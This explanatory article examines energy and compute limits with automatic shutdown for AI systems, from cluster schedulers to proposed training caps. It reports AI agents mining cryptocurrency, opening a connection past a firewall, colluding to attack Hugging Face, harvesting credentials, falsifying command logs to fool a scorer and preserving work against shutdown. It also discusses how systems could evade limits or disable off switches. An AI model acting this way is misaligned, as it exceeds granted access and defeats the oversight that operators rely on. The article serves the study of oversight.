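# Energy and Compute Limits with Automatic Shutdown for AI Systems

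## What is a resource limit with automatic shutdown?

A resource limit with automatic shutdown is a safeguard that measures how much computation or electricity an AI system uses. It slows or stops the system when use passes a set level, without waiting for a person to decide. Operators of large computers use such limits to share their machines fairly and keep costs down. Researchers and policy groups have proposed similar limits for the largest AI training runs to protect public safety.

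*Zeus* (2022) describes a working example, software for people who repeatedly train the same kind of neural network and want to find the settings that waste the least electricity. It tries different settings from one run to the next and tracks a combined total of the energy and time each run uses. It stops a run when its total reaches twice the lowest total of any earlier run. If the lowest earlier total was 50 units, the software stops a new run at 100, even if the network has not finished learning.

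A safeguard of this sort has five parts: the quantity measured, the meter, the trip threshold (the level at which the safeguard acts), the action, and the party who sets the threshold and can reset the safeguard. In Zeus, the quantity is a combination of energy and time, and the meter is software that reads the chips' built-in power sensors. The trip threshold is twice the lowest value so far, and the action is to halt the training job. Whoever runs the job sets the threshold and can start the job again.

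### Quantities and meters

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step on numbers, such as one multiplication. The size of a training run is its total number of operations, while the speed of a chip is the number of operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, which makes the chip's speed the reading on the speedometer.

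Most large AI jobs run on accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and many policy proposals use one GPU, Nvidia's H100, as their yardstick. It can perform about 10^15 operations per second, according to the conversion used in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). Real jobs rarely reach this rated speed, because chips wait for data and for each other. The share of the rated speed that a job achieves is its utilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, estimates that 16 H100s would take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. At full utilisation, dividing 10^22 by 16 × 10^15 gives 625,000 seconds, or 7.2 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the job would take 18 days. A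 limit on operations would stop the job at the same point in both cases, whereas a limit on days would stop the slower job after fewer operations.

Electricity has the same pair of measures. Power is the rate of use at a given moment, in watts. Energy is the amount used over a period, in joules. One watt for one second is one joule, and one kilowatt-hour is 3.6 million joules. GSI's technical guide *Slurm* explains that Slurm, a scheduler that assigns jobs to the machines of a computing cluster, reports both figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip. At that rate, it uses about 10,000 kilowatt-hours every hour. Converting operations into energy requires assumptions about the chip and the job, which a later section sets out.

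Measured energy use depends on where the meter is. A GPU's own sensors don't measure the energy used by the ordinary processors, memory and fans, or lost in the power supply. In tests of AI agents on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) found that GPU readings captured only 55–59 per cent of the energy that the whole system used. A budget of 100 kilowatt-hours, enforced on those readings alone, would let the whole system use roughly 170 to 180 kilowatt-hours before shutdown.

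Cooling the computers takes additional electricity. Data centres express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the facility's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (Kamatar, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) suggests multiplying the measured energy by this ratio when charging users for their jobs. With a PUE of 1.3, for example, the facility uses 130 kilowatt-hours for every 100 that reach the computers.

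Where several jobs share a machine, the operator must also divide the energy reading among them. *Enabling users to work sustainably on shared institute computing resources* (2026) describes how one cluster, used mainly by students on deep learning courses, does this. Its software samples each GPU up to ten times a second and divides the GPU's energy use among programs according to how heavily each one uses the chip. Metered power strips account for the remaining energy, used by parts such as memory and fans, which the software divides among the jobs in proportion to their running time. The resulting estimate tends to be too low for a job that starts after a long idle period, because the utilisation figure misses short bursts of activity.

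### What happens at the threshold

A trip threshold can be fixed or, as in Zeus, change with experience. A threshold that is too low halts healthy jobs (a false trip), while one that is too high lets faults continue undetected (a missed trip). The interval between readings adds further error. Thompson (2023), in *Terminating Jobs based on GrpTRESMins*, a message to the Slurm users' mailing list, reported that the scheduler appeared to update its usage tally every five minutes and cancelled jobs once the tally had crossed the limit. A 10-megawatt facility uses more than 800 kilowatt-hours in five minutes, so it could exceed an energy limit checked at that interval by as much.

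The mildest action is an alert, which may achieve little on its own. Kamatar and colleagues had people choose machines for computing jobs in a web-based game. Showing players how much energy they used did not change their choices, but players who had to pay for energy used 40 per cent less.

Throttling goes further and slows a system by reducing the resources it can use. A common form is the power cap, a limit on the watts a processor can draw. The MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center caps its processors at 150 or 250 watts, about 60 to 80 per cent of their full power, according to MIT Sloan's *What is power capping?*. The effect depends heavily on the cap's level. For the reasoning tasks in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, power draw never reached the caps of 600 and 500 watts per GPU. A 400-watt cap lowered power draw without slowing the work, while a 300-watt cap cut performance sharply.

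Two actions go further than throttling: a pause, in which the system saves its state so that it can resume, and an outright halt. Designers often arrange several actions in stages. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) gives an AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps, a fixed budget of computation for each problem. The agent receives a notice after each tenth of the budget and, at nine tenths, an instruction to finish. If it has not finished when the budget runs out, the system submits its latest work, which may not be the version the agent would have chosen.

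Whole clusters can have staged limits too. The Energy Aware Runtime, software documented by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), includes a manager that aims to keep a cluster's energy use over a given period below a maximum. *Gestión de límites de energía globales para centros HPC* (Tomás Berjaga, 2020), a thesis on that manager, describes two modes. In manual mode, the software monitors consumption and leaves the response to the administrator. In automatic mode, it changes the machines' settings itself, with a choice of warning levels up to one called "panic". Only the automatic mode is a safeguard in the sense used here. In 2020, the manual mode was in production, while the automatic mode was an initial design that Tomás Berjaga extended and tested on up to 26 machines. In the current system, according to BSC, the central manager only detects the problem, and the individual machines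 respond.

A resource limit also involves a party who sets it and can lift it. Sweden's National Supercomputer Centre (NSC) has what it calls a hard limit, which blocks projects that have used too much computing time. NSC's *The hard limit for how much computing time a project may use* also lists exceptions. A blocked project can still run test jobs, run jobs of under 24 hours when enough machines are idle, and force through a few more jobs, up to a tenth of its monthly allocation. These exceptions make sense when the aim is to share computing time fairly, but each would be a gap in a safeguard against a dangerous training run.

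### Training runs and live services

AI systems use computation in two phases. During training, a program processes large amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights. Training is usually one long job on a closely connected cluster. During inference, the finished model responds to requests. A single response takes far less computation than training, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that all of a widely used model's responses together can take several orders of magnitude more.

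An interruption affects the two phases differently. Training programs regularly save a checkpoint, a file that holds the weights, the state of the learning procedure and the current place in the data. After a halt, the operator loads the last checkpoint and repeats only the work done since. With hourly checkpoints, a halt loses half an hour of work on average, in a run that may last for months. The pause itself does not change the saved model, but the operator also pays for the idle chips.

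A live service cannot make up for an interruption this way. Its operator can easily reload the model, but users want answers when they ask, and requests made during a halt fail unless another system handles them. A threshold that would be a nuisance in training can therefore cause a serious outage in a service, which is a reason to throttle a service before halting it.

### Limits on a rate and limits on a total

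Operations per second and watts are rates, while operations and joules are totals, so a limit on one does not replace a limit on the other. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one. A training cluster working at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^27 operations after 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A cluster at half that speed would take 232 days to reach the same total. A cap on the total alone would end both runs, but an operator could still build a faster cluster and reach 10^27 operations in a week. A rate cap would limit the cluster's speed but would never end the run.

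The distinction also determines what a safeguard must do to a job that is already running. SchedMD's *Resource Limits*, the manual from the developer of the Slurm scheduler, says that when a group reaches its limit on resources in use at one time, new jobs wait in a queue. When the group reaches its limit on cumulative use, Slurm kills the running jobs that draw on that resource and admits no more. A scheduler can enforce a limit on simultaneous use by refusing to start new jobs, but a running job can cross a cumulative limit just by continuing to run, so the scheduler must either kill it or work out beforehand whether it will fit. SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)* lists energy, along with processors and memory, among the resources that Slurm can track or limit.

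Slurm also has a setting called "safe", which makes the scheduler start a job only if the remaining allowance is enough for it to run to completion. The scheduler then never kills the job for exceeding a limit, even if an administrator lowers the limit while it is running. This keeps users from losing half-finished work to a limit, but it also removes the automatic shutdown, so cutting a running job's allowance does not stop it.

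A limit on total use also needs a time period over which use is counted. Slurm can gradually reduce the weight of past use or reset the tally at intervals. Barnett gives the example of a cap of 10^21 operations a month. Under that cap, a developer could complete a run of 10^22 operations in ten months by saving a checkpoint at the end of each month, unless the rule also counted operations across the whole run.

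### Three uses of a limit

The most common use is for an operator, the party that runs the computers, to protect itself against faults, waste and runaway costs. Zeus, Slurm's quotas, the Barcelona energy manager and the agent's budget are all examples. The operator owns the meter, sets the threshold and bears the consequences if the limit triggers by mistake, so it has every reason to want accurate readings.

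A legal compute threshold can trigger duties instead of a shutdown. It sets a number of operations above which a rule applies to a training run or a model. The duties include reporting, testing a model's capabilities and monitoring incidents. A developer that crosses the threshold must meet them but may continue training. No device stops the run, and the developer can estimate the number of operations before it begins. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* traces the idea through President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The article recommends using the threshold as a filter to select models for closer scrutiny. Most existing legal thresholds trigger duties, though news reports and political arguments sometimes treat them as ceilings.

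A hard cap would forbid or physically stop a run above a certain size, but hard caps on AI training are so far only proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for international agreements and separated "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the eight gave numbers, and their strict limits on training ranged from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. At the low end, Scher and colleagues proposed that an international body monitor training from 10^22 operations and that training above 10^24 be prohibited.

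A prohibition still depends on somebody noticing the breach and acting on it, so it is not an automatic shutdown. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) propose tamper-proof hardware that counts operations and halts a run about to exceed its authorised limit. They also note that an operator could evade the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones, each below the cap on its own chip. An operator under a hard cap may well have a motive to do this, unlike one guarding against its own faults. These proposals therefore need an outside verifier to check what the computers are running without relying solely on the operator's meter.

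## What is such a limit meant to prevent?

A limit on computation or electricity is useful only if heavy consumption tends to accompany something worth stopping. Proponents want to stop four things: faulty jobs, systems that take resources nobody gave them, training runs large enough to produce dangerous abilities, and deployed systems that act faster or more widely than people can respond. Heavy consumption is closely linked to faulty jobs and more loosely linked to the other three.

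### Faulty and runaway jobs

An operator who has run many similar jobs can estimate how much energy and compute a normal one will use. A program stuck in a loop, or a network that has stopped learning, keeps using both without getting closer to finishing. Stopping a job also loses little work if it can restart from a checkpoint. So once a job has used far more than expected, the operator does better to stop it and find out why. Zeus applies this reasoning to repeated training runs. The argument is weakest for a new kind of job, because the operator has no earlier totals to compare it with.

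Here harm does rise with consumption, since the waste is itself the harm. Runaway use can also bring down a service that others depend on. On 4 July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI sent so much traffic to an internal server for software packages that the server stopped working, according to OpenAI's technical report on a security incident that month. A cap on requests would probably have kept it running. But the engineers who investigated the outage found that agents had gained administrator access to the server, and a cap that silently slowed the traffic could have delayed that discovery. Outsiders can also overload a model deliberately by sending requests that take an unusual amount of computation to answer.

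### Systems that take resources nobody gave them

Stephen Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argue that many different goals would lead an AI system to seek resources. A system that pursues a goal favours actions that make success more likely, and computing power, money and access to other machines help with almost any goal. Systems with very different goals will therefore tend to seek the same things, unless their goals or training rule it out. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) gives the example of money, which is useful to acquire first for many purposes. A resource limit also assumes that a system acquiring more computing power would measurably increase someone's resource use, because computation takes chips and electricity.

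A case from China shows how that last premise can fail. A team backed by the technology company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME to carry out software tasks, using reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that the agent used GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by performing many calculations. In what the team considered the most striking instance, the agent also opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, creating a way into the machine that bypassed the firewall's checks on incoming traffic. None of this was requested in the prompts or required for the tasks.

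The team learned of the problem early one morning, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal machines. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code.

The mining would probably not have triggered a limit on total consumption, because the agent used chips already set aside for training and so drew on the same allowance. Training progress per kilowatt-hour would have fallen, but the drop would have been visible only if mining took a sizeable share of the chips' time, and the team's account doesn't include that share.

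Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case with the theory of convergent goals. The evidence for that reading is thin. The team calls the behaviour an "instrumental" side effect of the agent's tool use, but describes no plan by the agent to spend the money on its task. Trial-and-error training can also produce actions that serve no further purpose.

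The incident at OpenAI offers better evidence. The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which each agent was to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave messages for one another on the package server, which OpenAI had rebuilt after the outage. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's scoring worked.

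Along the way, the agents took over a computing environment that another organisation was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base. They also gathered passwords and access keys, often without a clear idea of how they would use them. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The model found a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials in 66 of them, though METR did not check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that some agents dropped their own tasks to pursue access and credentials that might help the group.

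This fits the theory better than the mining does, because the agents wrote down why they wanted these things. But they may have learned the habit in training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more frequent during one of the training runs for the main model involved, and sometimes earned a reward.

As for abnormal resource use, both METR and OpenAI describe the outage of 4 July, which came before the attack. The other alerts in OpenAI's account came from a network scan and unusual use of credentials, rather than from a power meter or a count of operations. The agents were mostly using computation that OpenAI had granted them.

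However, they got around the way OpenAI had divided it, which was to give each agent its own budget. The agent that started the message board concluded that its task was impossible and passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. The individual budgets therefore did not limit what the group could spend on a shared project.

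### Training runs beyond a dangerous scale

A hard cap on training computation is meant to prevent the creation of a superintelligence that nobody can control. Models trained with more computation tend to be more capable, as the section on training thresholds discusses. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre argues that training at some scale could produce such a superintelligence. He considers it risky to wait and test the finished model, because a developer that has paid for it will be under great pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal it. Computation can be measured before then, and it depends on scarce chips that only a few companies can make. Aguirre therefore argues that governments should stop training at a fixed total of computation, before such a model exists.

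Aguirre concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Unless the cap is quite low, he expects it to allow systems that could seriously disrupt society. Better algorithms might eventually require a lower cap or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant.

The OpenAI incident shows that a model's scale can be a poor guide to its risk. An internal research model drove most of the attack. It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public, but OpenAI had trained it to be especially persistent and to work with other agents. METR attributes about 95 per cent of the agents involved to the research model and 5 per cent to Sol, though this split also depends on how many of each OpenAI launched. In a later experiment that allows a cleaner comparison, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym,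 then added the instructions and surrounding software from its public product. These additions could reduce the tendency more than a hundredfold, with no change in the computation used for training.

These results weaken the case for using training size as a measure of danger. They matter less to Aguirre's argument, which requires only that no training method can produce an uncontrollable system below the cap. That premise becomes harder to defend each time developers get the same ability from less computation.

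### Systems that act too fast or too widely

A limit on a deployed system is meant to give people time to respond. Suppose they need *T* seconds to notice and stop harmful behaviour, and each action takes the system *c* operations. If a cap holds the system and all its copies to a combined *R* operations per second, they can take at most *RT/c* actions before they are stopped. With a cap of 10^15 operations per second, 10^13 operations per action and a response time of one hour, the maximum is 360,000 actions. Halving the cap or the response time halves this maximum, but a more efficient model that needs half as many operations per action doubles it.

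The formula counts all actions equally, though some do far more damage than others. It also shows why a rate cap does little without quick detection. OpenAI reports that its agents went from running code in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours, on 11 and 12 July. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July. If the agents' progress had been proportional to their computing speed, OpenAI would have had to slow them roughly fourteenfold to receive its alert before they gained that access. Earlier detection would have achieved more than slowing the agents. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced, in which software reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

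A rate cap must also cover the combined rate of all the copies. OpenAI's agents were running in parallel, so even with a modest speed limit on each, hundreds of them could still have divided the work.

### Cheap harms and expensive good work

Some harmful acts need almost no computation. ROME's unauthorised connection to an outside machine took a few commands, whereas mining keeps chips busy for as long as it lasts. The connection was arguably more dangerous, since it could have given an outsider control of the machine ROME was running on. The attack on Hugging Face grew quickly after one agent found that uploading a specially built dataset made the platform reveal its own files. Finding that method took a great deal of computation, but other agents soon repeated it with very little.

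The opposite error is to stop heavy users that do no harm. In METR's investigation, for example, staff used AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, spending roughly $400,000 in computing credits over six days. A safeguard that responded only to consumption might have halted their attempt to find out what had gone wrong.

Consumption was still informative in the OpenAI case, where OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. This is probably because agents with impossible tasks kept going until they looked for other routes. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Smaller budgets would have ended many of these runs before the agents found one another, but they would also have defeated the purpose of the test, which was to find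 out the most that the models could do. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, so a budget small enough to prevent the trouble would also have cut short a lot of ordinary work.

Supporters of resource limits can reply that a safeguard doesn't have to catch everything if others catch what it misses. Aguirre describes the cap on computation as a backstop to be used alongside legal liability and safety regulation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that companies are building defences in layers because a powerful system runs on many computers and can't be shut off at a single point. Some layers monitor for suspicious behaviour, while others stop agents or cut off the resources they need.

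Layers of safeguards help only if they miss different things. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic ran an AI monitor ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and 20 of them never. If its misses had been random, even a monitor that caught only eight of the 40 in each trial would have left about four undetected after ten trials. The monitor evidently could not detect some attacks, so running it again would not have helped. A resource meter might catch some of those, since it measures something other than an agent's words and actions, but only if they use an unusual amount of computation.

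### When the system can foresee the halt

The reasoning behind instrumental convergence also applies to shutdown. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose goal is to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable the switch even if it places no value on its own survival. If developers wait until a system is dangerously capable before they shut it down, it may already be able to stop them.

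Instead of disabling a switch, a system could more easily evade a resource limit by staying just below the threshold, moving work to another machine or falsifying the readings. The OpenAI agents showed they had the skill to falsify readings when they found a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found traces of this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The cases it found were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than avoid a halt. Even so, these cases suggest that a meter should not depend on software that the agent can reach.

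The agents responded to the end of their own runs in more complicated ways than the coffee example suggests. Several agreed to experiments that were likely to wreck their own task because the results would help the others. Some handed over their notes before their budget ran out, or left scripts to send information to the board after they had stopped. They preserved the shared project, so ending one run at a time did little to slow it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's leading coordinators. METR believes that some outside process killed them but does not know which. Activity on the board then dropped sharply.

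Conitzer proposes addressing the problem by making shutdown the system's main goal and useful work its second. The developer would place the system inside two nested sandboxes, which are software environments that isolate a program from other machines. The inner sandbox would be deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability could break out and reach a simple off switch just outside. The outer one would be as strong as possible. A system too weak to escape the inner sandbox would do its work, while a dangerously capable one would escape and switch itself off. For instance, if unrestricted internet access would be dangerous, the developer could set up a web page that shuts the system down after a single visit and tell the system about the page.

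A level of ability triggers shutdown here, rather than an amount of consumption. Conitzer compares the arrangement to a safety valve that opens at a set pressure. Its main attraction is that the system wants to be shut down, so it has no reason to hide from the safeguard. But if the arrangement were combined with an energy budget that also triggered a halt, the system could get what it wanted by wasting electricity, and every job would end in an unwarranted shutdown.

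Conitzer lists the assumptions needed to prove that the idea works. For every dangerous set of abilities, there must be a lower set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox. Developers must test a system at that lower level before they build a more capable one. That system must escape and press the button immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger systems. Under these assumptions, nobody builds the dangerous system, because development stops when a weaker one presses the button.

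Each assumption could fail. Developers may not foresee every dangerous ability, or abilities may jump past the warning level from one model to the next. Training may not instil the intended goal. Even a system with the goal of being switched off might do damage while pursuing it, for example by creating other AI systems to make sure it stays off. Conitzer also worries that people would come to depend on a system that one day escapes and shuts down.

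OpenAI's conduct before the attack casts doubt on the assumption that people will stop after a warning. On 27 June, its staff traced a suspicious network scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and judged that they did not need to stop the run. After the outage in July, staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package server. Staff repaired the weaknesses they had found and resumed the cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

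## Should the limit count operations, energy or power?

An operator that runs familiar jobs on its own cluster can set the limit in operations, energy or power, whichever is easiest to measure. It knows how fast its chips work and how much electricity they draw, so it can convert one figure into another. The choice matters more for a rule that must cover many operators and last for years, because newer chips perform more operations per joule.

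### Converting operations into electricity

Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives about the same figure for recent frontier models, the most capable of their time. Suppose each chip has a rated speed of 10^15 operations per second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation. The run then needs

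10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the energy is

2.5 × 10^11 seconds × 1,400 watts = 3.5 × 10^14 joules,

or about 97 gigawatt-hours (GWh), each a million kilowatt-hours. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would draw 140 megawatts and finish in 29 days.

The speed matches NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022. NVIDIA's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion operations per second, but that figure relies on sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, or almost exactly 10^15 operations per second.

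The power figure is less certain. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, and a server with eight of them draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip before cooling, according to NVIDIA. An overall figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is therefore plausible only if the servers run below their maximum or the cooling is very efficient. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that a whole facility at peak draws 2.44 times as much power as its GPUs. It multiplies 1.53 for the rest of the server by 1.14 for switches and other equipment and 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses. It derived these factors largely from a newer NVIDIA design, but applied to the H100, they give 1.7 kilowatts per chip and 119 GWh for the run. At the one kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten assume, the run would use 69 GWh.

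At 30 per cent utilisation, the run would need a third more chip time and, if the chips drew the same power, about 130 GWh. A calculation from the data sheet alone, with H100s working at their full rated speed and no servers or cooling to supply, would give only 19 GWh, a fifth of the estimate above.

NVIDIA's newest chip, Rubin, is now in full production. NVIDIA lists its speed as 4 × 10^15 operations per second in the same 16-bit arithmetic and says that a 100-megawatt facility can hold 40,000 of the chips, which is 2.5 kilowatts per chip. On those figures, the run uses 43 GWh, less than half as much as on H100s.

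The number format can affect speed more than the choice of chip does. A chip can store each number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), but Rubin is over four times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the earlier GB200 in 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, but only about 1.6 times as fast in 16-bit.

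The table repeats the conversion for both chips and both formats, always at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chip and format | Rated speed (FLOP/s) | Power per chip | Energy for 10^26 operations | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 10^15 | 1.4 kW | 97 GWh | 29 days on 100,000 chips |
| H100, 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 1.4 kW | 49 GWh | 14 days on 100,000 chips |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 2.5 kW | 43 GWh | 18 days on 40,000 chips |
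| Rubin, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10^16 | 2.5 kW | 10 GWh | 4 days on 40,000 chips |

The 8-bit rows are probably optimistic. Faster arithmetic leaves a chip waiting longer for data, which tends to lower its utilisation.

### How quickly chips become more efficient

A reasonable current estimate is that AI chips perform about 40 per cent more operations per joule each year. Epoch AI has used this figure since *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) and repeated it in November 2026. The newer page also gives a doubling time of about 2.7 years, which is inconsistent because efficiency growing by 40 per cent a year would double in about two years. A doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of about 29 per cent a year. That is close to the rate implied by the page's comparison of two NVIDIA chips, in which the B200 of 2024 does roughly three times as much computation per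 watt as the A100 of 2020.

Other data also suggest that progress has slowed. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *To Store or To Regenerate?* that the energy per 16-bit operation fell by about 31 per cent a year, which means about 45 per cent more operations per joule each year. But it fell elevenfold between NVIDIA's leading chips of 2016 and 2020, and only about threefold between those of 2020 and 2024.

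All these rates come from data sheets, which give rated speed and rated power. Google has published figures closer to actual use for its own AI chips, called TPUs. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that carbon emissions from the electricity used to perform 10^18 operations fell from 793 grams on the TPU v4 of 2021 to 195 grams on the Ironwood of 2025. If the electricity was equally clean for both chips, energy per operation fell about fourfold in four years, an efficiency gain of 42 per cent a year. Peak performance per watt rose sixfold over the same period, partly because the peak figure for Ironwood uses 8-bit arithmetic.

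Google's efficiency gains were also very uneven. Its 2023 chip was only about a tenth more efficient than its 2021 chip, but Ironwood was then 3.7 times as efficient as the 2023 chip. Suppose a regulator had set an energy budget to suit the 2021 chip and tightened it each year, assuming that efficiency would rise by a steady 40 per cent annually. By 2023 even the newest chip would have needed nearly 1.8 times the energy allowed to complete the intended computation. By 2025 the budget would have been about right for Ironwood, but the older chips could have completed less than a third of the computation within it.

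Measurements of finished models answering requests show slower progress. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) compared the H100 with the B200, released two years later, at equal response speeds. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons of language models, with a median saving of 35 per cent, or about 24 per cent more work per joule each year. Individual results ranged from 82 per cent less energy to 53 per cent more, partly because large models fit on fewer B200s, which saves energy. For image generation, the median saving was 15 per cent.

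### What each kind of limit would allow

A government that wanted to stop training at 10^26 operations might have set an energy budget of 97 GWh when the H100 was new. On Rubin chips, the same budget would now allow 2.2 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic and up to 9.8 × 10^26 in 8-bit. Even if the number format stayed the same, efficiency gains of 40 per cent a year would raise the permitted total tenfold in about seven years.

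The government could cut the budget by 29 per cent a year to compensate, but operators don't all replace their chips at the same time. A budget of 43 GWh, which is right for Rubin chips using 16-bit arithmetic, would stop a cluster of H100s at 4.5 × 10^25 operations, less than half the intended limit. Separate budgets for each chip and number format would solve this problem, but they would amount to a limit on operations, and the government would need to know which chips and formats the operator was using.

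A limit on operations loosens as developers find ways to train equally capable models with less computation, but not as chips improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of this saving, all roughly three- to fourfold a year. A fixed energy budget loosens with both algorithmic progress and more efficient chips. If algorithms improve threefold and chips by 40 per cent in a year, the energy needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of 4.2. Both limits therefore need revision, but the limit on operations needs it less often.

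A limit on operations also needs a rule for number formats. A 4-bit multiplication is much less precise than a 16-bit one, but each is one operation. Counting them equally makes the limit stricter for developers who use short formats, while weighting them by length requires a justification for the weights. Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats shorter than the 8 or 4 bits now common, so this problem may not get much worse.

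The main drawback of counting operations is that an outsider can't do it without the operator's records. A developer works out the total from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from logs of how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation. A utility that knew only that its customer had used 97 GWh could not tell whether the customer had performed 10^26 operations on H100s, performed nearly ten times as many on Rubin chips, or done no training at all.

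Energy is much easier for an outsider to measure, because utilities already meter it for billing and their meters do not depend on the operator's software. But a utility's meter covers one site, and a training run may use several. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres. A site may also generate its own electricity. Ostrovsky describes how xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. The 100,000-chip cluster in the example also uses 140 megawatts. A verifier would need meters on any on-site generators too.

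A site's total also includes much besides the run in question. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 5.7 per cent of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, while other research and development took 64.5 per cent. Under a company-wide energy budget, a developer in that position could cut back on experiments and train a model several times larger without exceeding the budget, even though the budget was meant to prevent such a run.

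Power is the quickest to measure, and large sites are hard to hide from grid operators. *From Chips to Grids*, a study by the think tank interface, notes that Europe's association of grid operators models data centres individually once they exceed roughly 50 to 100 megawatts at one connection point. But a power cap limits only the rate of energy use, so it can slow a run but not end it. The example cluster would still reach 10^26 operations in about 289 days if it were held to 14 megawatts, a tenth of its normal draw. Adding a maximum duration would close this gap, but the limit would then be an energy budget (140 megawatts for 29 days is 97 GWh), which would allow more operations as chips became more efficient.

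An operator can also get more computation from the same power without buying anything. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* (Narayanaswamy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA software that adjusts a chip's clock speeds, memory and connections to suit the job. The software saved up to 15 per cent of the energy while keeping performance above 97 per cent of its normal level. In a facility at its power limit, the saving lets the operator run more chips, which raised total output by up to 13 per cent.

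Power becomes a poor guide to the size of training runs over several years. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year, while Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training computation has grown fivefold a year. At those rates, power rises fourfold in two years and computation rises 25-fold. Better chips and longer runs account for much of the difference. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete 10^26 operations in about 46 hours, so a power cap that let it run normally for two days would not prevent a run of that size.

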